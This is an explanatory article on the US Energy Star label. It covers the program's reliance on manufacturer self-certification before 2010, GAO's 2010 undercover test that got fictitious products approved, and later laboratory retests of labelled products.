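# Self-certification and third-party verification in the Energy Star program

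## What is Energy Star, and what is self-certification?

Energy Star is the US government's voluntary label for energy-efficient products. A manufacturer that puts the label on a refrigerator claims that it works at least as well as comparable models and uses less energy. Labelled products generally beat the federal minimum standard, the legal limit on energy use for every model on sale, by 10 to 25 percent, according to *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. Until 2010 most manufacturers self-certified, meaning that they vouched for their own products. That year GAO reported that its investigators had posed as manufacturers and obtained the label for 15 products that did not exist. Since January 2011 an independent organisation has had to approve each product before it can carry the label.

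The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) founded Energy Star in 1992 as a way to cut pollution without regulation. The label first covered only computers and monitors. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that the Department of Energy (DOE) joined in 1996 and took over the criteria for refrigerators, dishwashers and room air conditioners, and that Congress wrote the program into law in 2005. A 2009 agreement between the agencies put EPA in charge of the brand and gave DOE the lead on test methods. The program now covers more than 70 product categories, along with homes, buildings and factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). The two agencies are moving its management to DOE.

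### Why a false label pays

Shoppers cannot see how much energy a refrigerator uses, and it is hard to tell at home too, because the electricity bill covers the whole house. Customers therefore have trouble catching a false claim about energy use, and by 2010 a good deal of money depended on such claims.

By 2009, over 40,000 models from more than 2,400 manufacturers carried the Energy Star label. Federal agencies had to buy Energy Star products, or products that a separate DOE program had designated as efficient, unless the agency head found in writing that an exemption applied. A household that bought a qualifying furnace could take 30 percent of the cost off its federal taxes, up to $1,500 over 2009 and 2010. Manufacturers could also claim a tax credit for making efficient refrigerators. Congress had set the thresholds for that credit separately, but GAO noted that models that met the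 Energy Star threshold often met those too.

The 2009 economic stimulus law also provided nearly $300 million for states to give as rebates to people who bought new Energy Star appliances. Hawaii gave $250 refrigerator rebates to more than 4,300 residents in three days, according to DOE's page *Hawaii Appliance Rebates*. By May 2011, states had paid 1.6 million rebates worth about $239 million, or roughly $150 each. Buyers of major household appliances received 88 percent of the rebates.

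The label also had value without a subsidy. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) studied the US refrigerator market and found that the label raised the prices of labelled models by 1 to 6 percent. That agrees with Houde's earlier estimate that buyers valued the label at $16 to $75. Survey estimates are much higher. In *Factors influencing willingness-to-pay for the ENERGY STAR® label*, Ward, Clark and colleagues (2011) found that people said they would pay an extra $250 to $350 for a labelled refrigerator. People are more willing to spend in an online survey than in a shop, so Houde's figures, which come from market data, are more reliable. On a model that sells 100,000 units, $16 to $75 each still adds up to between $1.6 million and $7.5 million for the manufacturer and retailer to share.

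Houde also found that shoppers who rely on the Energy Star label ignore EnergyGuide, the mandatory tag that estimates each model's running costs. The label is all or nothing. A refrigerator that misses the threshold by 1 percent earns none of the premium or rebates, and one that beats it by 10 percent earns no more than one that barely qualifies. Manufacturers designed their models accordingly, so refrigerators in Houde's data cluster at the federal minimum and at the Energy Star threshold, with few much better than the threshold. A small exaggeration can therefore be worth a lot, especially to a company whose new model narrowly misses the threshold.

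Many participating companies and organisations told GAO that they needed the label to sell in many markets. According to Houde, applying for it cost manufacturers essentially nothing for most of the program's history. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, but the program could not assume that manufacturers had no reason to cheat.

### What one refrigerator had to do

For example, a refrigerator might have 14 cubic feet of space for fresh food, a 4-cubic-foot freezer on top, and no ice dispenser in the door. To earn the label in 2009, it had to meet the ENERGY STAR (2007) rules for refrigerators and freezers, which took effect in April 2008.

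The rules began with a threshold, which the program calls a specification. Bigger refrigerators may use more energy, and freezer space counts for more than fresh-food space, so the calculation starts from an "adjusted volume":

14 + (1.63 × 4) = 20.52 cubic feet

For this type of refrigerator the federal maximum was 9.80 times the adjusted volume, plus 276, in kilowatt-hours a year:

(9.80 × 20.52) + 276 ≈ 477 kilowatt-hours a year

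Energy Star required 20 percent less, or about 382 kilowatt-hours a year. A labelled model therefore used about 95 kilowatt-hours a year less than an ordinary one, saving about $11 at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour.

The test procedure specifies how to measure the number that is compared with a threshold such as 382. DOE's procedure called for running the refrigerator with its doors shut in a room at 90°F. Real kitchens are nearer 70°F, but people keep opening the door, and the extra heat in the test room was meant to account for this. The shortcut is reasonable and gives repeatable results across laboratories, but it also lets engineers design for the test. They could make a refrigerator save energy whenever its doors stay shut for hours, which happens throughout the test but rarely in a family kitchen. The 2007 rules required manufacturers to disable any such feature during the test. They also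 required heaters that would run in normal use to run during the test, and the defrost heater to behave as it would in normal use.

Finally, someone has to check that this model went through that test with a result of 382 or below. In 2009 the manufacturer did this. The rules required refrigerator makers to "self-test their equipment", and the program asked them for a form with the efficiency figures but no outside test results.

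A weakness in any of the three can make a label unreliable. In October 2008, *Consumer Reports* criticised all three. According to GAO's summary, the magazine objected to lax qualifying standards, federal test procedures that had not kept up with technology, and a reliance on manufacturers to test one another's appliances and report misconduct.

These faults are independent of one another. GAO found in 2007 that some products qualified based on the energy they used in standby mode, without counting what they used when fully running. Because of this weakness in the specification, the label would have been a poor guide to the electricity bill even if every manufacturer had been honest and every laboratory perfect. The test procedure was also flawed. *Consumer Reports* and DOE's Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, both found that manufacturers could use computer controls to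 manipulate the results. A refrigerator whose electronics respond to the test's hot room and shut doors will score as well in an independent laboratory as in the manufacturer's.

The dispute over self-certification is only about who checks that a product qualifies. Having an outsider do the check does not change the threshold or the test method. If a labelled refrigerator uses more electricity in a kitchen than its maker reported, the maker may have lied, or it may have accurately reported the result of a test that does not resemble use in a kitchen. An independent check addresses the first problem, but the second requires a better test.

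### Who vouches for the refrigerator

Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, define the standard terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020). The "first party" is whoever provides the product, the "second party" is anyone with an interest in using it, such as a purchaser, and a "third party" is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A first party's statement that a product meets the requirements is called a declaration, and only a third party's statement is called a certification.

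Strictly speaking, then, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms, and the refrigerator maker submitted a declaration. The term is still used, and it means that a manufacturer declares that its own product meets the requirement, with no outside confirmation before it uses the label. The program published a list of qualifying models on its website, which may have looked to shoppers like government approval. For refrigerators, the list contained what manufacturers had reported.

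If a manufacturer pays an outside consultant to work on its behalf and under its control, ISO and IEC still class the consultant's work as first-party.

Under third-party certification, a certification body that neither makes nor buys the refrigerator reviews the test data and decides whether the model meets the requirement. According to ENERGY STAR's *Certifying Products*, the company that sells the refrigerator under its brand must today use a laboratory and a certification body that are both recognised by EPA, and it must have the certification before it markets the model as Energy Star. The laboratory may be the company's own if a certification body has enrolled it in a program for witnessing or supervising manufacturers' tests, so a refrigerator can be third-party certified without leaving its maker's premises for testing.

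In the reverse arrangement, an outside laboratory tests the product but no outside body certifies it. After the test, someone still has to check that the result belongs to this model and came from the right procedure, and then state that the model passes. Even before 2010, the program required outside laboratory results for a few products, including compact fluorescent bulbs, which is why GAO called it a self-certification program only "for the most part".

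This means relying on the laboratory and the certification body instead of the manufacturer. Both are usually accredited, which means another outside body has formally found them competent to do a stated kind of work. A2LA, for example, offers accreditation for Energy Star work to both laboratories and certification bodies, according to its *EPA ENERGY STAR Accreditation Program*. Accreditors assess the organisation and how it works, but don't evaluate individual products.

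*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US government's standards institute, explains that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant international standard. Other accreditation bodies may then assess them. The top level of the hierarchy therefore also uses self-declaration, but the bodies making the declarations do not sell the products being certified.

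Carnahan and Phelps treat declarations as a legitimate alternative to certification. They write that a declaration is the usual choice when a product that falls short does little harm, when there are suitable penalties for selling one, or when there is a good way of getting it off the market. A refrigerator that uses 95 kilowatt-hours too many hurts nobody, so letting manufacturers declare compliance was reasonable on the first ground. The other two grounds depend on somebody finding the noncompliant refrigerator after it has gone on sale.

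### Checks before sale and after sale

A check before sale determines whether a product gets the Energy Star label. The check after sale, called verification testing, involves taking a labelled product, such as a refrigerator, from the market and testing it again. A model that fails can be disqualified, which means it loses its right to the label.

These checks catch different problems. Before sale, a certification body can reject a refrigerator that doesn't meet the threshold or doesn't exist, but it can't foresee that the factory will later switch to a cheaper compressor. Testing a unit from a shop can detect that change. By then, however, some customers have paid the premium for a refrigerator they will use for years, and the state has paid the rebate.

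Both self-certification and third-party certification can be combined with testing after products go on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, certification bodies now retest a share of the certified models in each category every year and must choose at least half of those at random. Under self-certification, DOE could test labelled refrigerators whenever it chose, and competitors sometimes tested each other's. When GAO's investigators presented their results, EPA and DOE officials agreed that the program relied on manufacturers' word and pointed to these later checks as the safeguard. GAO had not tested the checks and could not say how well they worked, but it replied that they leave time for a fraudulent product to reach customers before anyone identifies it.

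## How did a product get the label before 2010?

The maker of the 382-kilowatt-hour refrigerator could put the label on it after signing an agreement, doing its own testing and filling in a short form. For a few other products, the maker also needed an outside test.

### From the agreement to the label

A company first had to become a partner by choosing the product categories it wanted to label, signing a partnership agreement and sending the paperwork to contractors working for EPA or DOE. Manufacturers promised to test their own products, label only those that met the specification, and report which models qualified and how many they shipped each year, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Can Strengthen Controls Protecting the Integrity of the Label* (2007). Most also had to offer at least one qualifying product within a year, according to EPA's *Maintaining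 the Value of ENERGY STAR* (2007).

The partner then received a login for My Energy Star Account, a restricted part of the program's website where it could download the logos. The program's rules required one of the partner's products to qualify first, but GAO found that staff sometimes sent the login sooner.

The manufacturer then filled out the Qualified Product Information form. For a refrigerator, the form required the type, adjusted volume and yearly energy use, in this case 382 kilowatt-hours. The manufacturer also certified that the model met the specification.

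EPA wrote that the two agencies reviewed manufacturers' test results and approved or disapproved them. A reviewer could redo the calculation from the three entries for a refrigerator and confirm that 382 kilowatt-hours was low enough for a model of that size. But the reviewer could not tell whether the refrigerator really used 382 kilowatt-hours or 450, because the only evidence was the manufacturer's own figure.

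Makers of home electronics and office equipment could instead use the Online Product Submittal tool, an automated system meant to save administrative costs. EPA officials told GAO that a person reviewed an entry only if the system flagged a figure as unusual. This check might have caught a misplaced decimal point, but it would probably have missed an understatement of a few percent in a monitor's energy consumption.

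For the products that EPA managed, companies could use the label as soon as their own test showed that a model qualified. Most reported new models to EPA only once a year, so a product could carry the label for up to a year before EPA knew about it. Staff told the EPA Office of Inspector General that reviewing the data before companies used the label would take too much time and labour.

In May 2006, EPA's contractor checked shops and found 21 television models that always carried the label but were not on the list of qualified products. Seventeen of them met the standard, but their makers hadn't finished the paperwork. Two had never qualified, and EPA was still reviewing the other two.

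### The products that needed an outside test

Makers of compact fluorescent bulbs had to send results from a laboratory accredited under a program of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The laboratory measured, among other things, how much light a bulb gave per watt, how bright it still was after 1,000 hours, and how well it survived rapid switching on and off.

After some utilities that promoted labelled lighting had received complaints about it, a group of utilities and efficiency advocates began buying and testing bulbs in 1999. Of the 182 compact fluorescent models the group had tested by the time of EPA's account, 75 failed at least one Energy Star requirement. DOE then ordered tests of every labelled reflector bulb, a type used in spotlights, and by December 2005 it had disqualified 50 of 65. Ninety-two percent of these bulbs met the requirement for light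 per watt, but only 63 percent stayed bright enough for 1,000 hours.

Bulbs got outside tests and refrigerators did not, perhaps because customers notice when a bulb goes dim but can't see that a refrigerator is using 10 percent too much electricity. Even for bulbs, DOE decided that pre-sale laboratory results were not enough, and it planned to add a third-party program of further tests from December 2008.

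The Home Ventilating Institute, a trade body, tested ventilating fans and kept a registry of those it had certified. A fan had to be in the registry to get the label, so program staff could check applications for fans, unlike those for refrigerators, against a source the applicant did not control.

Compact fluorescent bulbs, LED lighting and windows needed independent testing to get the label, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Management of the ENERGY STAR Program* (2009). Manufacturers self-certified their products in the other five categories that DOE managed: refrigerators, clothes washers, dishwashers, water heaters and room air conditioners, some of which are among the heaviest users of electricity in a home.

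### What else stood behind the label

For most products, the agencies counted on manufacturers to be honest and to report competitors that weren't. Officials also told GAO that the threat of prosecution would discourage false claims. Some product forms warned that lying to the government was a crime, but they cited Title 19 of the US Code instead of Title 18. Lying on the form was still a crime despite the wrong citation. The partnership agreement had no such warning.

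EPA also tested some products after they went on sale. An independent laboratory obtained units from the market, usually of the most popular models. If one failed, its maker had 30 days to send more information to support the original claim. If that information did not resolve the failure, EPA took the model off the qualified list, but shops could keep selling existing stock with the label for another six months. These tests did not cover refrigerators, which were DOE's responsibility.

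### Warnings before the undercover test

EPA's Inspector General warned in 1997 that as more shoppers looked for the label, manufacturers would come under pressure to supply labelled products and misuse would become more likely. EPA agreed to consider spot tests, but it did not run the first ones until 2002, ten years after the program began. Staff had thought testing too expensive and time-consuming.

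In 2007 the EPA Office of Inspector General reported that EPA had tested 160 models in 9 categories by the end of 2006, when about 44,000 models qualified for the label. Computers had carried the label since 1992, but EPA first tested them in 2006. In the 2006 budget year EPA had $18.2 million for product labelling, of which it set aside $70,000 (0.38 percent) for testing and 35 percent for outreach.

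EPA was testing about two product categories a year and had excluded 14 of its 48 categories from testing. At that pace, it would have needed 17 years to test each of the other 34 once. EPA excluded the 14 because trade associations or other bodies already had ways of checking those products. But manufacturers did not have to join the trade associations' programs, and EPA could not show the auditors that it received or reviewed the results.

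The auditors also criticised how EPA chose and tested products. In five of the ten rounds, the laboratory tested only one unit of each model, so nobody could tell how much units of the same model varied.

EPA replied that self-certification was common and generally effective, and that there was no evidence that it did not work. As examples, it said that manufacturers test their own appliances for the EnergyGuide tag and food companies measure the nutrients they list on their packaging, both without prior approval. EPA added that it tested products to deter cheating and find widespread problems, which was cheaper than testing enough products for statistically valid results.

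The auditors answered that EPA did too little testing to deter anyone or to know whether the system worked, though they had no objection to self-certification itself. This is a good answer to the "no evidence" argument, because EPA was unlikely to find many failures with so little testing.

Still, the available results were reassuring. EPA reported that three of the 172 models it had tested through 2007 failed. *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2009) found that 118 of 120 labelled units passed the office's own laboratory tests. But most of these products were electronics and none were refrigerators, so the results are weak evidence about the large appliances that DOE oversaw.

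In its October 2008 issue, *Consumer Reports* criticized the standards for those appliances as lax because too many products qualified. EPA's guideline called for about 25 percent of the products in a category to earn the label, but until shortly before the investigation 92 percent of dishwashers did, according to Facility Executive's *Consumer Reports Finds Energy Star Program Standards Lax and Tests Out-Of-Date* (2008). A tighter standard had lowered that share to about half. The magazine's publisher called for independent verification of test results and more spot checks.

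Consumer Reports' main example was a French-door refrigerator. Its maker claimed it used 540 kilowatt-hours a year, but the magazine measured 890, according to Builder's *Supply Side*. Some or all of the gap may have come from the test procedure, because Consumer Reports (2010) described its own energy test as tougher than DOE's.

Kathleen Hogan, director of EPA's Climate Protection Partnerships Division, objected in *EPA Defends It's Energy Star Program* that the article "misleads consumers". Hogan wrote that the 25 percent figure was a starting point for a new specification and that the program aimed to increase the share. Hogan also said that EPA tested products "where warranted" and made spot checks.

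The point about market share is reasonable, since having most dishwashers become efficient is a good result for a program meant to reduce energy use. Hogan's answer on testing was weaker, given how few products EPA had tested. On refrigerators, the agency conceded that the federal test procedure needed review, according to Architect's *Energy Star Program Under Fire From Consumer Reports*.

After the 2007 findings about EPA, DOE drew up a plan to check its products more carefully and police the use of the label. It also asked a panel of outside experts, including manufacturers and retailers, to review the program. In October 2008 the panel concluded that weak oversight of testing and certification was the program's most significant shortcoming, and that self-reporting for some products was unreliable. In October 2009 the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the department had not carried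 out its plan.

The auditors also reported that, after a manufacturer complained about two competitors, an independent testing service found that refrigerators from both failed the specification, although their makers had certified them. One company's refrigerators used more than twice as much energy as it had claimed. This is better evidence against self-certification than the magazine's figure of 890 kilowatt-hours, because the testing service tested the refrigerators against the Energy Star specification. But a couple of cases cannot show how common the problem was.

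DOE officials told the auditors that they had no independent testing program because one would cost too much, manufacturers would resist it, and the industry already policed itself. The auditors were not persuaded, because manufacturers had sat on the panel that called self-reporting unreliable, and self-policing had not kept the faulty refrigerators out of shops. DOE's management generally agreed with the findings and said that its new agreement with EPA, signed that September, would improve testing.

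### The case for the old system

The officials' worry about cost had some basis. EPA spent about $24,000 testing 16 computers and about $24,000 testing 20 monitors, or $1,200 to $1,500 a model. At that rate, testing all 44,000 qualified models once would have cost $53 million to $66 million. EPA's entire Energy Star budget in 2006, which also covered homes and buildings, was about $50 million.

The government could not have tested every product itself, but it could have tested far more than it did. Ten times as much testing would have taken less than 4 percent of the labelling budget. Manufacturers could also have paid for testing. In 2005 EPA began requiring makers of household light fixtures to pay independent laboratories to test models that the agency selected.

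Self-certification was also fast. EPA argued that a closer check before labelling would mean "undue delay to the private sector", and delay matters to a company trying to get a new model into the shops. An honest manufacturer would have had to wait, and perhaps pay a laboratory, without its product becoming any more efficient.

Participation was also voluntary. Energy Star saved energy only if companies joined and shoppers bought the labelled products, and it had done well at both. By 2007 about 2,000 manufacturers had joined, more than 70 percent of households recognised the label, and EPA estimated that the program had saved Americans about $16 billion on that year's energy bills. If stricter checks had driven many manufacturers away, the program might have saved less energy even though the label was more reliable.

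DOE's experience with bulbs suggests this fear was exaggerated. Manufacturers had to use an accredited laboratory, yet about 90 percent of compact fluorescent products qualified for the label, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Refrigerator makers might have reacted differently, but they also had a lot to lose by leaving. Energy Star had to persuade companies to join in 1992, but by 2009 many companies said they could not sell in some markets without the label, so the agencies were in a position to ask for more proof.

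## What did the 2010 undercover test do, and what did it find?

Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO investigators posed as manufacturers and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 products they made up. The program approved 15, rejected 2, and had not responded on the other 3 when the investigation ended. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, the top Republican on the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, had asked for the test. GAO dated its report March 5, 2010, and released it publicly on March 26.

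GAO submitted false claims through the application process to see whether anyone would stop them. Earlier auditors had reviewed the agencies' records and tested real products.

### Four firms and 20 products

The investigators set up four fictitious manufacturing companies that consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. The fax numbers they gave were out of service. They used invented names that nobody could trace to GAO. They planned the test from public information, including the earlier audits, which had described the program's weak points, so a dishonest company could have prepared in the same way.

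Each firm sent in a partnership form with a contact person and the kinds of product it claimed to make, and all four became partners within two weeks. Program staff didn't phone the firms or visit their addresses, and they approved two of the four without looking at their websites. All four received their logins before any of their products had qualified, so they could have downloaded the label and printed it on anything.

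GAO chose product types that mattered to taxpayers, such as those where federal agencies had to buy efficient versions or buyers could get a tax credit. It also looked for types where the application process seemed to include some safeguard. EPA was responsible for 16 of the products and DOE for the other 4.

The investigators gave every product figures that met its specification. If they had invented the refrigerator described earlier, they would have entered 382 kilowatt-hours a year or less. The test could therefore show whether anyone would check that a qualifying figure was true, but not whether reviewers would notice a figure that was too high.

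The products became less plausible as the test went on. The first ones were about as efficient as models already on the program's list. Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, told Graham in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that these went through "without any real scrutiny", so the team tried odder products to see what would raise suspicion. The team claimed that some were at least 20 percent more efficient than anything similar on the list. The strangest were a gasoline-powered clock radio and an "electric office hammer".

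### What got through

The program approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Staff had asked the firm to hurry so that the monitor could join the list of qualified products before the 2009 holiday season. The program posted a refrigerator on its website within 24 hours of the application. It approved a dishwasher within a day and a clothes washer on the day the investigators submitted it. If the three appliances had been real, their buyers could have claimed rebates in some states, and their maker could have claimed federal tax credits for producing them.

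Other approvals took longer, but not because reviewers were more careful. A printer took a month and qualified without the product literature that the program required. A metal roof panel took about as long, and the program accepted test results that the investigators had made up. EPA approved 12 of its 16 products and DOE approved 3 of its 4, or 75 percent at each agency.

The gasoline-powered clock was 18 inches high, 15 inches wide and 10 inches deep, about the size of a small generator. The investigators named it "Black Gold", described it as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet", and submitted it through the automated system for electronics and office equipment. EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures were plausible.

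In *Audit Finds Vulnerability of EnergyStar Program* (Wald, 2010), EPA official Maria Vargas gave a different account, saying that the automated system was only a first screen and that a person reviewed every certified product. "I don't think I'd admit that," Collins replied. If Vargas was right, a person reviewed and approved the gasoline-powered clock radio. The account that officials gave GAO is more likely, since the system sent only unusual figures to a person.

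Staff did question the dehumidifier, which the investigators had falsely claimed was 20 percent more efficient than the best similar model on the list. They wrote to ask the company whether the figure was right. The investigators, replying as the company, confirmed it by email without sending any evidence, and the dehumidifier qualified.

They asked nothing about a geothermal heat pump, which heats a house with warmth from the ground, although the investigators claimed a similar margin for it. Much more money could have been at stake with the heat pump, because buyers could take 30 percent of the cost, including installation, off their federal taxes, and Congress had just removed the cap on that credit. The credit on a $20,000 installation would be $6,000.

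The investigators also claimed that the room air cleaner was at least 20 percent more efficient than its competitors. The photograph they posted on the firm's website showed an electric space heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. The program approved it in 11 days. EPA officials said checking company websites was one of their safeguards, but they agreed that in this case the check had either failed or never happened. The program also approved a water cooler from a firm whose website did not mention water coolers.

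Two of the four fake firms then received purchase requests from real businesses that had found them on the Energy Star website, and one was asked for large, recurring orders of a power adapter. Celia Kuperszmid Lehrman, an editor at *Consumer Reports*, told Waters that the website listings were the most disturbing part because shoppers would assume that a listed product had qualified (*Energy Star program is under fire*, 2010).

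### With and without an outside check

The program relied on what the manufacturer told it for 16 of the 20 products and required some confirmation from an independent organisation for the other 4. The table below groups GAO's results by this requirement.

| | Products | Approved | Rejected | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check required | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside check required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
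| All products | 20 | 15 | 2 | 3 |

The program rejected none of the products that needed no outside check. After more than three months, it still had not replied about two of them, a battery charging system and the electric office hammer. Staff may have had doubts about these two or may not have reached them.

The four products that needed an outside check fared differently:

- **Ventilating fan.** The investigators stated that the Home Ventilating Institute had tested theirs. A reviewer checked with the institute, found that it had not, and rejected the fan.
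- **Compact fluorescent bulb.** DOE rejected it because the firm had no test results from an accredited independent laboratory.
- **Room air cleaner.** It had to meet a limit on ozone emissions set by Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, and the form asked for the laboratory's file number. The investigators left that box blank. When staff asked whether the product met the standard, the investigators confirmed by email that it did, and the program approved it.
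- **Decorative light string.** The investigators sent invented results from an invented accredited laboratory and had received no answer when the test ended.

Two trade magazine articles, Architect's *Energy Star Under Fire* and Builder's *Energy Star in Harsh Media Spotlight*, misreported these results, saying that two of the four products "were eventually allowed through". Only the air cleaner was. The light string was still waiting for a decision. The mistake matters because it makes an outside check appear to fail half the time. Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing* more accurately reported that the check sometimes failed because officials did not always validate the outside data.

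Four products are a very small sample. If the two rejections had fallen at random among the 20 products, both would have landed on these four about 3 percent of the time (6 of the 190 possible pairs). But GAO did not pick its products at random, so this is only a rough guide. The better evidence is that GAO knew the program had rejected both the fan and the bulb because of the outside requirement.

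The air cleaner also had to meet an outside requirement, an ozone standard, but this made no difference because nobody contacted Underwriters Laboratories. Although the standard had nothing to do with energy use, the laboratory could have told staff by phone that it had no file on the product. GAO attributed the two rejections to officials who checked with the outside body instead of trusting the firm, so an outside requirement helped only when staff confirmed with that body that the product had met it.

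The light string could have been the most informative of the four, since it would have tested whether a forged laboratory report could get a product the label. An applicant willing to invent an efficiency figure may also be willing to invent the laboratory that measured it. Reviewers who read only what the applicant sends are still taking the applicant's word, even if the report carries a laboratory's name.

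GAO concluded that the program needed at least some third-party testing to be called certification instead of self-certification. The air cleaner case suggests that someone also needed to contact the tester.

### Limits of the test

The program approved 15 of GAO's 20 products, but that share is not a reliable failure rate for the program because it depends heavily on which products GAO chose. The program would have approved 88 percent if GAO had submitted only the 16 products that needed no outside check, and it might have approved none if GAO had submitted only fans and bulbs. GAO wrote that it had not designed the work to test all of the program's controls systematically.

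The investigators also never offered the fake products for sale, so retests of products bought in shops and complaints from competitors could not have caught them. The results therefore don't show how well those safeguards worked.

GAO also did not examine any real products, so nearly every labelled refrigerator could have performed as its maker had reported. Lehrman, whose magazine had criticised self-certification for years, told Waters that cheating did not seem "rampant" and that the magazine's own testing had not found widespread cheating.

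Unlike a real manufacturer, the investigators did not risk prosecution or the loss of a brand and customers. GAO showed that a dishonest company could get the label easily, but not how many companies would try. The program accepted four new companies with little more than a website and a mailbox, and companies like these have fewer reasons to be honest than a large appliance maker, which has good reasons to protect its reputation.

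Greg Kutz, who ran GAO's investigations unit, told Leamy (2010), in *Undercover Investigation Faults Energy Star Program*, that the public had a right to know what the program "is and isn't", and that for many products it was self-certification.

### How the agencies answered

GAO briefed EPA and DOE before publishing its report. Officials agreed that the program relied largely on manufacturers' honesty, but said other controls protected the label once products were on sale. They cited competitors reporting one another, yearly retests, and a twice-yearly survey of labels in shops. EPA conceded that it retested only high-volume products because of limited resources and other priorities.

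GAO objected that such checks come too late. It also cited the two Inspectors General, who had recently found that neither agency had a robust process for testing products on the market.

The officials also relied on the forms' warning about false statements, which cited the wrong law. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, the cited section once listed imports subject to duty, and Congress removed it in 1962. The correct law, in Title 18, provides for a fine or up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally*. Wald reversed the mistake, reporting Title 19 as the correct citation.

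Officials agreed to fix the citation. The error probably never encouraged anyone to lie, but a threat of prosecution deters people only if they think somebody might discover the lie, and nobody was checking most of GAO's products.

In a news release of March 19, a week before the report came out, EPA (2010) announced that DOE had begun testing about 200 models of six common appliances, including refrigerators. EPA also said the agencies were working on a system under which approved laboratories would test every product. It argued that consumers could already trust the label, because 59 of the 60 products in its Inspector General's 2009 tests had passed. The one that failed was a printer that took too long to go into sleep mode.

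In April the agencies were still quoting the resulting figure of 98 percent, according to Waters. The figure suggests that most labels were accurate, but it does not rebut GAO's finding that a false claim could easily get through. The tests behind the figure also did not cover refrigerators.

EPA also wrote that the agencies had taken action against 35 manufacturers in four months. The dated entries in the release show that most of these actions concerned products that already needed outside tests or rules unrelated to Energy Star. Twenty-five of the manufacturers made compact fluorescent bulbs, which already needed outside tests. Another six made showerheads and had come under suspicion over federal water standards, and one made air conditioners and heat pumps and had broken the reporting rules for the federal minimum standards. One company lost its partnership, partly for misusing the logo.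 Only LG and Haier, whose disputes with DOE continued into 2010, faced action because labelled appliances used too much energy.

Vargas told Wald that there had been "no fraud" and that consumers had no problem, because the products never existed. Some outsiders agreed. Flisrand (2010), in *Is the Energy Star critique throwing the baby out with the bathwater?*, called the nonexistent products a red herring, since nobody could lose money by buying them. Flisrand was more worried that staff had not questioned the heat pump's efficiency and that refrigerators needed no outside test at all.

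The fake products cost shoppers nothing, but the program would have treated a real refrigerator with an invented energy figure the same way it treated the invented refrigerator, because in both cases the reviewer saw only a form with a good number on it. Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble* noted that Vargas's remark mostly drew more attention to the lack of testing before approval.

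In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program*, Senator Collins argued that taxpayers would lose twice if real companies did the same. They would pay extra for an appliance that did not save energy, and they would fund the rebates and tax credits that encouraged people to buy it. According to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack*, Collins also worried that unscrupulous competitors could undercut honest manufacturers. A company that only claims its appliances are efficient does not have to pay for better insulation or a better compressor.

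On the day GAO released the report, the agencies acknowledged in a joint statement that it raised important issues but maintained that consumers could have confidence in the label (Frommer, 2010, *Energy Star fails GAO's fraud test*). The agencies had started on reform before they saw the results. In December 2009, during the investigation, EPA published a plan for independent tests of most products before they could carry the label.

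GAO supported that plan but pointed out how long it had taken. Eighteen years after computer monitors first carried the label, the program still had no independent check on the manufacturers' figures, and it had just approved a fictitious monitor.

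## Were self-certified products on sale as efficient as claimed?

Most self-certified products were probably as efficient as claimed. EPA's Inspector General reported in November 2009 that 118 of 120 labelled units met the Energy Star specification in laboratory tests. Large appliances did worse in DOE's tests the following year, when about one model in ten fell short.

### The Inspector General's test of electronics

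The EPA Office of Inspector General wanted an independent check on manufacturers' own testing. Between December 2008 and February 2009, its staff bought two units each of 60 labelled models: 20 DVD and audio products, 20 computer monitors, and 20 printers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, tested all 120 units against the Energy Star specifications.

Every monitor and every DVD or audio product passed. The only two units that failed were printers of the same model. The auditors wrote that they found no evidence that self-certification had let unqualified products into the program.

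Sixty models are too few to settle whether self-certified products were as efficient as claimed. The two units that failed were the same model and shared a design, so they count as one failure in 60 models rather than two in 120 independent trials. If the auditors had chosen the 60 models at random, the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with the result, would be roughly 0 to 9 percent.

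They picked models from the program's list that major retailers had in stock, rather than drawing them at random. That is a sensible way to find out what ordinary shoppers were getting, but it favours established brands. An obscure company with a website and a rented mailbox, like the ones GAO invented, was unlikely to be sampled, and a confidence interval does not account for that.

These products also met the requirements easily. The labelled monitors beat their specification by 16 to 55 percent. DVD and audio products had to use less than 1 watt in standby, and the labelled ones averaged 0.56 watts, with a maximum of 0.89. A manufacturer whose monitor beats the threshold by 30 percent does not need to lie to get the label. The laboratory also checked products against the threshold, so a manufacturer could have exaggerated its figures somewhat and still passed.

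EPA's own retests had produced similar results, with three failures in 172 models from 2002 to 2007. Two were office machines that took too long to enter sleep mode, and the third was an air cleaner that removed too little dust for the power it used. The failure count is slightly low because it leaves out a dehumidifier and a monitor. According to EPA, both failed at first, but the agency recorded them as passes after new units did better. That was fair for the dehumidifier, which had probably been damaged in shipping. The monitor had a software error that its maker corrected before the retest, but anyone who had already bought one may have had the faulty version. Some of the 172 models did not carry the label.

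In 2009 EPA tested another 20 televisions and 16 imaging products, such as printers, and reported that all of them complied. The evidence on electronics is therefore fairly consistent, although nearly all of it comes from popular models with low thresholds to meet.

### What an accurate label told buyers

After early results showed labelled products beating the Energy Star specification, the auditors also tested unlabelled ones, which they had not originally planned to do. They bought two units each of five unlabelled models per category. Of the unlabelled units, 60 percent of the DVD and audio products, 80 percent of the monitors and 40 percent of the printers met the specification. Two of the ten unlabelled DVD and audio units used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones.

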